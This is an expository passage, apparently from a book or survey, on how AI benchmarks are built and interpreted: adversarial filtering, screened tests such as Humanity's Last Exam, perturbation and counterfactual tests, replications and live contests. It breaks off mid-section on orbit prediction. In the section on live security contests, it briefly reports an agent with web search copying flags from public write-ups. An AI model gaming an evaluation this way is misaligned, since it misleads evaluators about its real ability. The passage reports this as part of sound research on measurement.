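Once an audit has found clues, the obvious remedy is to remove them. Adversarial filtering does this automatically by removing or replacing the items that are easy for a chosen model. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to build a test of common sense. Each SWAG question gives the beginning of a video caption, such as one about a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and four possible endings. The right ending comes from the real caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

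The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and the filter began with nine of them.
2. The filter split the questions at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trained a group of classifiers on the training questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the test questions, it looked for wrong endings that the classifiers easily rejected. It replaced up to two per question with endings from the pool that the classifiers found more convincing.
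5. It made a new random split and repeated the process until the classifiers stopped getting worse.

The classifiers used only features of style, such as an ending's length and the words in it, so any success they had almost certainly came from a shortcut rather than from knowledge of what pianists do. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Human workers then removed wrong endings that were nonsense or too plausible. On the finished test, people scored 88%, the best existing model scored 59.2%, and guessing would score 25%.

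Within months BERT, a language model from Google, had scored over 86%. One newspaper ran the headline "Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence". *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) examined this result by training and testing BERT on altered versions of the questions. Without the captions, BERT still scored 74.8%. Scrambling the words of each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With the captions removed and the endings scrambled, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the complete questions. BERT had largely learned to recognize machine-written text, using clues too subtle for SWAG's classifiers to detect.

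The researchers tried filtering the same machine-written endings again with BERT as the classifier, but its accuracy never fell below about 75% because the endings were too clumsy. When a better language model wrote them, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. The new test, HellaSwag, combined the better language model with the BERT filter and added passages from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT scored 47.3%. The questions were also hard for another model, which had scored 59% on SWAG but scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

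Filtering also selected many "wrong" endings that were reasonable, so people scored only 60% on the video captions before the final human check. Replacing these endings raised the human score to 94%. A filter that selects questions a model gets wrong will also select questions whose official answer is doubtful.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a machine to write wrong answers, but a simpler filter called AFLite works on questions that already exist. Its inventors used it to build WinoGrande, the large collection of pronoun puzzles that helped a language model solve the original Winograd schemas. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues then tested it on several well-known datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

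AFLite uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random subset of the items. Each classifier then predicts the answers to the items left out of its subset. An item's predictability is the share of predictions for that item that are correct. In each round, AFLite removes the most predictable items above a threshold, up to a fixed number, then retrains the classifiers on the remaining items. It stops when too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

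Suppose AFLite is filtering six items. In each round, it leaves each item out four times and removes at most two items, with a threshold of 75%. The scores are invented.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man sleeps on a bench | Nobody is on the bench | Contradicts | 4/4, removed | |
| Two girls play football | The girls are not playing | Contradicts | 4/4, removed | |
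| A dog runs along a beach | An animal is outdoors | Follows | 3/4 | 3/4, removed |
| A chef slices onions | A person is preparing food | Follows | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| A woman drives to work | A woman is in bed | Contradicts | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| The swimming pool is empty | Nobody is swimming | Follows | 0/4 | 2/4 |

In the first round, the classifiers learn to associate "nobody" and "not" with contradiction. This lets them answer the first two items correctly but makes them get the swimming pool item wrong every time. Once the first two items are gone, nothing leads the classifiers to misjudge the pool item, and its score rises to chance. Only the dog item reaches the threshold in the second round, so AFLite removes it and stops with three items left.

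Repeating the filtering matters because removing one clue can create another. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that the answer is *not* a contradiction. In a large dataset, retrained classifiers can learn the new clue, and AFLite can then remove the items it gives away. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass, the language model RoBERTa still scored 72.1% on the remaining items. With repeated rounds it scored 62.6%, compared with 92.6% on the original dataset. Training it on an equally small random sample reduced its score only to 88.3%, so the smaller dataset explains little of the fall.

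On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, filtering lowered the best model's score from 84.4% to 63.5%. The remaining pictures were more varied. Those of monarch butterflies, for example, included a cocoon.

Scores would also fall if the filter had removed easy questions of any sort, so training on the filtered data gives better evidence that it removed shortcuts. The researchers tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share many words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. On one group of these pairs, it scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 46.3% after training on a filtered third of it, so it had apparently learned to rely less on shared words. On several other tests, the filtered data made little difference. People's scores on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had removed some questions that were easy even without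 shortcuts.

WinoGrande's history resembles HellaSwag's. In 2019 the best model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, while people scored 94.0%. By March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on WinoGrande and 95.3% on HellaSwag, where it matched people. Models have improved so much since then that neither test is likely to be much use for comparing today's leading systems.

### Tests that depend on the filter

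Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four tests separately with each of 18 language models and gave every version to all 18. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the tests harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model.

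The models' ranking depended heavily on which model had filtered the questions. Nearly every model dropped several places on the version it had filtered itself. Some of the reshuffling was probably noise, because a few questions can change the order when the scores are close.

The same bias can arise when people write questions to defeat a model. In the second and third rounds of collecting a dataset called ANLI, workers wrote inference questions and saw immediately whether a model called RoBERTa had answered correctly. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues later tested on those questions scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa scored well below that, so a low score on such a test partly reflects which model the questions were written to defeat.

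Five people had labelled each inference question, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed about the questions that remained. These questions might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Without rejecting filtering, Phang and colleagues suggest that evaluators try several filter models and avoid judging a test's difficulty by the model that filtered it. Combining filters might make comparisons fairer, but it would not solve the problem of disputed questions. For those, they suggest asking models to predict how human answers are distributed, instead of scoring the models against a single official answer.

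These faults cast more doubt on a low score than on a high one. A model may fail because the filter targeted it or because the official answers are wrong, and neither would help it pass. A very high score on disputed questions would still be suspicious, because the model could have learned the annotators' habits.

### Low scores on the first day

shash42 objects to a cruder kind of filtering, in which the makers of a test keep only the questions that a leading model gets wrong. Suppose the model misses 30% of the questions and the makers keep those. They can then announce a test on which the model scores 0%. But if its mistakes were random, a new model of exactly the same ability would be expected to score 70%, and people would mistake this for enormous progress.

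As shash42 acknowledges, real mistakes are not that random. In a more realistic set of 100 questions, no current model can answer 20, and any leading model gets each of the other 80 right seven times out of eight. The first model misses all 20 of the hard questions and 10 of the others. An equally good model should get an average of 8.75 of those 30 right, or 29%. The apparent progress is smaller than before, but there is still no real progress, because the two models are equally good.

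The choice of filter also matters. SWAG's style classifiers had no common sense, so anything they could exploit could reasonably be called a shortcut. But a leading model may answer a question because it has the ability being tested. Removing every question it can answer makes the test harder without making it a better measure of that ability. shash42 therefore advises test makers to ask what a model could do, and what it still couldn't, if someone trained it on similar questions until it scored 90%.

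People usually defend such screening by pointing out that a test cannot distinguish between models that all score 95%. They are right, and shash42 does not object to hard tests. But a low score on a test's first day is evidence only that the test is hard, not that it measures what it is meant to measure.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test that its makers screened against leading models. They gathered questions from nearly 1,000 experts, offered $500,000 in prizes, and tried each question on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They required every model to fail a question if its answer was a word or number, but allowed one model to get a multiple-choice question right because it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening,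 and human reviewers helped reduce these to the final 2,500.

At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores were "partially by design". But there is little sign that the exam was unfair to the models used for screening. Grok 2, which was not used for screening, scored 3.0%, and DeepSeek-R1, which was not used either, scored 8.5% on the questions without images.

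The screening models had already failed nearly all of these questions, so their launch scores mostly reflect lucky second attempts and the allowance for multiple choice. Together these added at most 8 points, far below the 70% in shash42's extreme case. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that the leading score had reached 38.3% by January 2026, and luck cannot explain most of that rise.

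Riemer and Peter think it means only that models have become better at the kinds of questions in the exam, because developers use the exam as a target. They give no evidence that would distinguish this from a broader improvement. But the exam does reward some narrow skills. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model could fail it because it lacks one obscure fact, and a later model could pass because its training data included the right anatomy paper. Even a correct answer to a harder problem can come from a faulty method.

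Wrong official answers are a more serious worry. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the screening models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong answer. Removing the questions the models get right leaves 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Any screening of this kind will concentrate errors, so checking the answers matters much more for a screened test than for an ordinary one. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After the launch, the organizers paid people to report errors and had students work through a sample of questions in full.

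### What a pass rules out

A system that passes a filtered test probably did not rely on the shortcuts that the filter could find. SWAG's filter could find differences in length and vocabulary, but BERT succeeded by detecting subtler differences in style that the filter missed. HellaSwag removed many of the clues that BERT could use in 2019, but a much stronger model may find clues that BERT would have missed. A filter as strong as the system under test would miss fewer clues, but it would also remove questions that the system can answer by real ability.

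In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the observer was 80% sure that the task needed the general ability, and gave a system without the ability a 50% chance of success if the task did not need it. Success then raised the observer's confidence that the system had the ability from 10% to 53%. If filtering cut that 50% chance to 10%, and nothing else changed, success would raise confidence to 85%. But if the system has a shortcut that the filter missed, the chance may still be 50%, and an observer who trusts the filter will be much too confident.

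## Changing the task under controlled conditions

Evaluators can change one feature of a question instead of filtering out the questions that a known shortcut can answer. Changing a feature that has nothing to do with the ability being tested should lower the performance of a system that relied on that feature, but not of one that has the ability. If the feature determines the right answer, a system with the ability should change its answer, while one using a shortcut will often repeat its old answer.

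The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts watched him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and described the tests in a 1907 book. In one series, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the tests knowing both numbers, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

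A horse that can add should do equally well whatever a bystander knows, so the result ruled out addition, but it did not reveal what Hans was doing instead. Pfungst put large blinkers on him and found that he answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst eventually noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question and raised their heads, without realizing it, when the taps reached the right number. Hans had an impressive ability to read these movements.

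### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the same idea to GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. The steps needed for a solution stayed the same. In another version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. They tested 25 models, including these five:

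| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solutions from their training data. Changing names and numbers supports this much less than the other kind of change does, because it made little difference to the best models and some of the smaller drops in performance may be noise.

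Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. After accounting for the tendency of all 50 versions of a problem to be easy or hard together, they found a statistically significant change for only eight models. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once they adjusted for this, the change remained significant for only four of the eight. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying large numbers is weak at arithmetic, but it may still understand the problem.

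Chance could explain why nearly every model did worse in the original study, because all the models took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to contain easy numbers, the scores would all tend to fall together. But a result that is not significant does not prove that nothing changed, and with only 100 original problems, a real fall of a few points is easy to miss.

### How to read a drop

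Suppose one system falls from 95% to 90% when evaluators change the questions, and another falls from 95% to 40%. If each version of the test has n questions, drawn independently, and the two scores are p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the fall is roughly:

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

| Scores | 100 questions per version | 1,000 questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 5 points, ± 7.3 | 5 points, ± 2.3 |
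| 95% to 40% | 55 points, ± 10.5 | 55 points, ± 3.3 |

With 100 questions, the smaller fall could easily be due to chance. The margin of error drops below 5 points only with more than about 210 questions per version. The larger fall is clear even in a small test.

Evaluators can do somewhat better by altering the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. If the first system goes from right to wrong on five of 100 questions and from wrong to right on none, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. If it goes from right to wrong on ten and from wrong to right on five, its score still falls 5 points, but chance would produce a result that lopsided about 30% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction in robustness tests.

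The two falls mean different things, if larger tests confirm them. The first system lost about 5% of its original successes, so whatever the change disrupted explains few of them. But its error rate doubled, which may matter a great deal to anyone who relies on it. The second system lost 58% of its successes, so most of its original score evidently depended on something the change removed. That wasn't necessarily a shortcut, because the new questions may be harder. If the answers are numbers the system could hardly guess, the 40% it still gets right also needs explaining.

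The drops in accuracy caused by irrelevant clauses in *GSM-Symbolic* are mostly of the second kind. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause generally did not fix this error.

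Some of the clauses are less obviously irrelevant than the one about small kiwis. In one problem, the solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A person might reasonably think the donation mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variable results from a schoolchild who understood mathematics, but they did not test any schoolchildren on the problems.

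Later models are much less easily distracted. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems and found that distracting context caused a collapse only in gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two 2025 models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, withstood the distraction and most changes of format and wording. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 256 classic syllogisms written in four ways and found that it did not need familiar vocabulary to reach the right verdict. GPT-5 judged 255 correctly when they used ordinary words, and all 256 when long strings of random symbols replaced the words.

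### Changing the rules

Evaluators can also change a task in a way that should change the answer. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) took tasks that language models did well and altered an assumption behind each one. For example, models were asked to add two-digit numbers in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine it is 100. Someone who had only memorized ordinary sums could not adapt to this change, because doing so requires understanding how carrying works.

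GPT-4 added almost perfectly in base ten and considerably worse in the other bases. It did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine and eleven, which hardly anyone uses. This suggests that its skill depended partly on practice with each base. But it got many of the unfamiliar sums right, so it had not merely memorized the answers in base ten.

Base nine is harder for people too. Most adults would be slower and make more mistakes, and nobody would conclude that they could not add. A fair comparison therefore gives people the changed questions as well. If people fall from 95% to 85% and a system falls from 95% to 40%, difficulty that affects everyone might account for 10 points of the system's fall, leaving 45 to explain. If people fall to 45%, only 5 points are left. Wu and colleagues also checked that models had understood the instructions, by asking easier questions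 such as which number follows 18 in base nine. (It is 20.)

This test no longer works well, because a current model that can run code can convert the numbers, add them and convert the result back in a single line. A correct answer would show that the model can use a computer, but it would be weak evidence that the model understands carrying.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the rules for two small models (3 billion and 7 billion parameters) that they had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. They first found that the usual held-out test revealed little. On a set of competition maths problems, the larger model scored 74.8% after training on separate problems and 74.4% after training on the test problems themselves. They took this to mean that keeping test problems unseen no longer makes a test demanding. It may also mean that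 this kind of training did not cause the model to memorize answers.

Another AI model then rewrote problems so that each one stated a false rule, and an answer counted as correct only if it followed that rule. The larger model's score fell to 41.2%, and the smaller one's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the examples given, the models used the familiar rule instead of the new one. One problem redefined the order of operations so that subtraction came before multiplication, but the model multiplied first.

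These are large falls, but some of the problems are odd. One says that the number of divisors of 12 is the sum of two quantities that mathematicians normally multiply, which gives 5. The model answered 6, which is the actual number of divisors. Another defines speed as time divided by distance but gives the official answer in kilometres per hour. A solver could get such questions wrong by reasoning sensibly. The researchers did not report how people did on the altered problems. They also did not report how the models would have done on them before the extra training, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

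Another of their experiments shows how easy it is to read too much into a small drop in score. They trained a model on a narrow group of problems and reported that this harmed its performance on the problems least like the training ones. Its score on those fell from 47.5% to 45.0%, but the test had 80 problems, so the model solved two fewer than before.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* moved further from familiar material by inventing rules for artificial languages. One set of instructions listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write a story in a language made of these pairs, the listed pairs typically made up 57% of the letter pairs in its output. When they showed it the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, the figure was 0.2%. Like Pfungst, the researchers had separated two things that usually go together, here seeing unusual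 text and having a reason to write it, and GPT-4o responded mainly to the reason.

Other tasks involved translating between invented languages by applying about 15 rules at once. All five models did better than random text when the languages used letters. In the hardest task, the answer was mostly digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the question. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 typically scored 0.65 when it could reason before answering, while GPT-4o scored 0.06 and two weaker models scored 0. Models of this generation could evidently follow rules that contradicted familiar patterns, but most did much worse when the output looked strange. The hardest task also had more rules than the others, so unfamiliar symbols may not explain the whole difference.

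### When a shortcut and the right rule disagree

A general fall in scores rarely shows which shortcut a system was using. Evaluators who suspect a particular shortcut can write questions where using it leads to the wrong answer.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with a test called HANS, whose name recalls the horse. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI, the sentence pairs discussed earlier, had learned to label the second sentence as following from the first whenever all its words appeared in the first. The training data encouraged this shortcut, since 2,158 pairs with that overlap fitted it and only 261 contradicted it.

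HANS contains 30,000 pairs with this kind of overlap, and the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor". A model that understood the sentences would do well on both halves, while one that used the shortcut would be right only on the pairs where the second sentence follows.

BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first, but when it did not, BERT was right no more than about one time in five in any category of pair. Guessing would have been right half the time, so scores this far below 50% are strong evidence that BERT was consistently applying the wrong rule. Online workers got about three-quarters of the HANS pairs right, with little difference between pairs where the second sentence followed and pairs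 where it did not. They found some sentences confusing, but they were not using BERT's shortcut.

With similar pairs added to its training data, BERT learned to answer them almost perfectly. Its earlier failure therefore came from what the original data had rewarded, not from a permanent limit of that type of model. The test questions have been public since 2019, so a high score from a current model would be hard to interpret.

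The same precaution is useful in newer tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asks models whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. A model that says yes too readily could score well on yes-or-no answers alone, so models must also give an assignment of true and false values that satisfies every condition.

### Failures caused by the test

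A system that has an ability can still fail if the test prevents it from showing that ability. This was the main issue in a well-known 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules and the method stay the same as disks are added, but n disks require at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small versions reliably and failed almost completely from ten disks upwards. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

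Alex Lawsen replied with a short paper that named Claude Opus as an author, and that he later said had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. It made three serious points:

- The models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions did not fit within the limit on their output.
- Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, yet the researchers had counted models as failing them.
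- When asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote a correct one.

If each move takes roughly ten tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), a ten-disk puzzle needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the output limit of 64,000. A thirteen-disk puzzle needs about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. The limit therefore makes failure on the largest puzzles meaningless, but it does not by itself explain failure at ten disks.

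*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) reran the experiments and found that each side had been partly right. Models easily solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of people, as long as a solution existed. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system told a small model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and took a vote among repeated answers. A model can know a method without being able to carry it out a million times without error, and a harness can supply much of that reliability.

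Less famous cases are probably common. In the 2026 logic tests, a model called Phi4-reasoning-plus often exceeded the output limit even on moderately large problems, which left answers cut off or unreadable. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) originally reported that GPT-5.4, set to reason only briefly, got 7 of 11 questions about rules with exceptions right. In a repeat test that recorded each response, the model got all 11 right. The paper withdrew the finding and blamed a probable fault in the test software. Before treating a failure as missing ability, evaluators should read some of the failed answers and check that the problems can be solved.

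### Asking for the rule

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A stressed student may perform below their competence, and a student who has seen the answers may perform above it. In a 2024 post, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called for tests that control for shortcuts and vary both the form of the questions and the concepts behind them.

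Mitchell has worked on this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reports that GPT-4 did far worse than people on such puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, given the grids as text, solved about 76% of 480 puzzles, compared with 73% for people.

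The researchers also asked the models to state the rule, and had people judge whether it captured the intended idea. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example, but the colour numbers were arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In other puzzles, similar rules happened to give the right answer.

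About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the rule was missing or too unclear to judge for roughly 19% of people's correct answers. People also saw pictures instead of digits, so they could not have used the colour numbers. A stated rule does not prove how a model found its answer, although the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

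When the models worked from images, their accuracy instead understated their ability to find the rule. With software tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often understood the transformation but made a mistake in reading or drawing the grid. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* found a similar gap in GPT-5's work on syllogisms. In the version with ordinary words, 16 of its 255 correct verdicts came with a wrong diagram. A score based only on final answers can therefore overstate an ability in one format and understate it in another.

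Beger and colleagues followed up the colour-number shortcut by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "#" in the similar ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The public evaluation set has 400 puzzles, so the margin of error on each fall is only about 6 points. The researchers suspect that training had fitted the model too closely to digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for the model to process.

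Another way to test whether a solver has the right rule is to make it apply the rule more times. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten grids to solve. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Impossible puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the researchers checked every puzzle by hand and at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of them.

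Getting all ten right is a strict standard, since a solver that always knew the rule but slipped on 5% of grids would do it on only 60% of the puzzles. The model did it on 23%, and its overall score of 63% is too low for occasional slips to explain. But if its successes had been scattered at random among the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. It probably had the full rule for some puzzles and a partial rule for many others.

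An experiment with a much smaller model supports the idea that partial rules are part of the problem. Mondorf and colleagues trained the model from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, and it solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles. When they instead gave it 24 examples of each rule, which fewer wrong rules could fit, it solved all ten grids in 58% of puzzles.

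## Fresh, held-out and unsolved problems

A maths problem with new names and numbers is still much like the problem it came from. To learn how widely an ability applies, evaluators can test a system on problems less like those it has practised. They can write new questions of the same kind, use questions written after the system's training ended, set a kind of task it has never seen, or give it a problem that nobody has solved. The less familiar the problem, the fewer explanations other than real ability remain for a success. But a failure becomes harder to interpret, because the new questions may also be more difficult.

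### Rebuilding old tests

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years. They kept the designs that scored best, so those designs might have become tuned to those particular photographs. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, where the originals came from, and closely followed the original labelling process. Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

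They split the difference between the old and new results into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is a model's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new tests, and D and D′ are the larger collections of pictures they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test. The second is any difference in difficulty between the two collections, and the last is chance, which accounts for only about one percentage point with 10,000 pictures.

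Comparing many models' scores can show whether the fall came from tuning to the old test or from a harder new one, which a single model's scores cannot show. The newest models' scores fell slightly less than those of older models. If tuning explained the fall, they should have fallen the most, because the newest models came after years of selection on the same pictures. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both.

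Difficulty was the more likely cause. Recht and colleagues had asked workers which pictures in a grid showed a given object, such as a particular breed of dog, and recorded the share of workers who chose each picture. They matched the new test to the original on this measure. When they instead used the pictures that workers chose most often, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. All these pictures had correct labels, but the average score changed by about 14 points depending on which ones were used.

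Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each new picture, so a doubtful picture could match a clear one by luck. Flickr supplied many doubtful pictures, so the new test contained more of them than it seemed to. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained.

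For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems like those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The new set, GSM1k, was written without help from a language model and matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who saw one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing, and people solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set.

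| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |

The largest fall was 8 points, and the leading models' scores hardly fell. The same seven of the 63 models took the top seven places on both sets. Some others changed rank, including Math-Shepherd, a model specialized in maths, which dropped from 12th to 20th.

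Models whose scores fell further tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, which suggests that some had partly memorized it. But the correlation was only 0.36, and Math-Shepherd's score fell a lot even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Math-Shepherd's training rewarded the right kind of reasoning for GSM8K, even if it never included the problems. Developers can also fit a model to a test without leaking any of it, by collecting similar training data or by keeping whichever version scores best.

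Contamination does not always matter much. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. The model had probably seen as much of the test as the others had, but it could have solved the problems without that exposure. Even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower on the new problems, solved half of them.

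These results are dated. Grade-school maths no longer distinguishes the leading systems, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

### Live contests

Live contests avoid that problem by continually supplying new questions. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve computer security puzzles, each of which hides a secret string called a flag. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five of these contests in 2025. The agents shared one team account to avoid crowding the scoreboard. Software between the agents and the contest kept each agent's progress separate and passed on only the first correct flag for each puzzle.

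Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two different harnesses. On average, the models solved 14.4% of 180 older puzzles, from contests held between 2017 and 2023, but only 6.3% of the live ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is weak evidence that rankings on older puzzles hold on live ones, because there were only about 176 live puzzles, judging from the percentages. Across both harnesses, GPT-4.1 solved 26 out of a possible 352, Gemini solved 22 and Claude solved 18.

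The older puzzles have public write-ups, which the models may have seen in training. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate nearly doubled, partly because it copied flags from those write-ups. In another experiment, they told two models to rely on reasoning and not on anything they remembered about the puzzle. The models then solved 35 out of 360 instead of 49, a fall of 3.9 percentage points. This is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 4.7 points by the formula in the previous section. It is also unclear whether a model can obey such an instruction.

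The live puzzles may just have been harder. The contests' official ratings suggest that they weren't, but these ratings are crude, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate difficulty from contamination. Comparing the share of human teams that solved each puzzle would help separate the two, as human solving rates did for GSM1k.

The models in this study are much less capable than current ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another cybersecurity test. A good result in a live contest would show that the system hadn't memorized the flag, but contest puzzles belong to familiar types, and a system could have practised thousands of each.

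### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can do almost perfectly on unseen items and still fail when the task changes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

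Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains these movements. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

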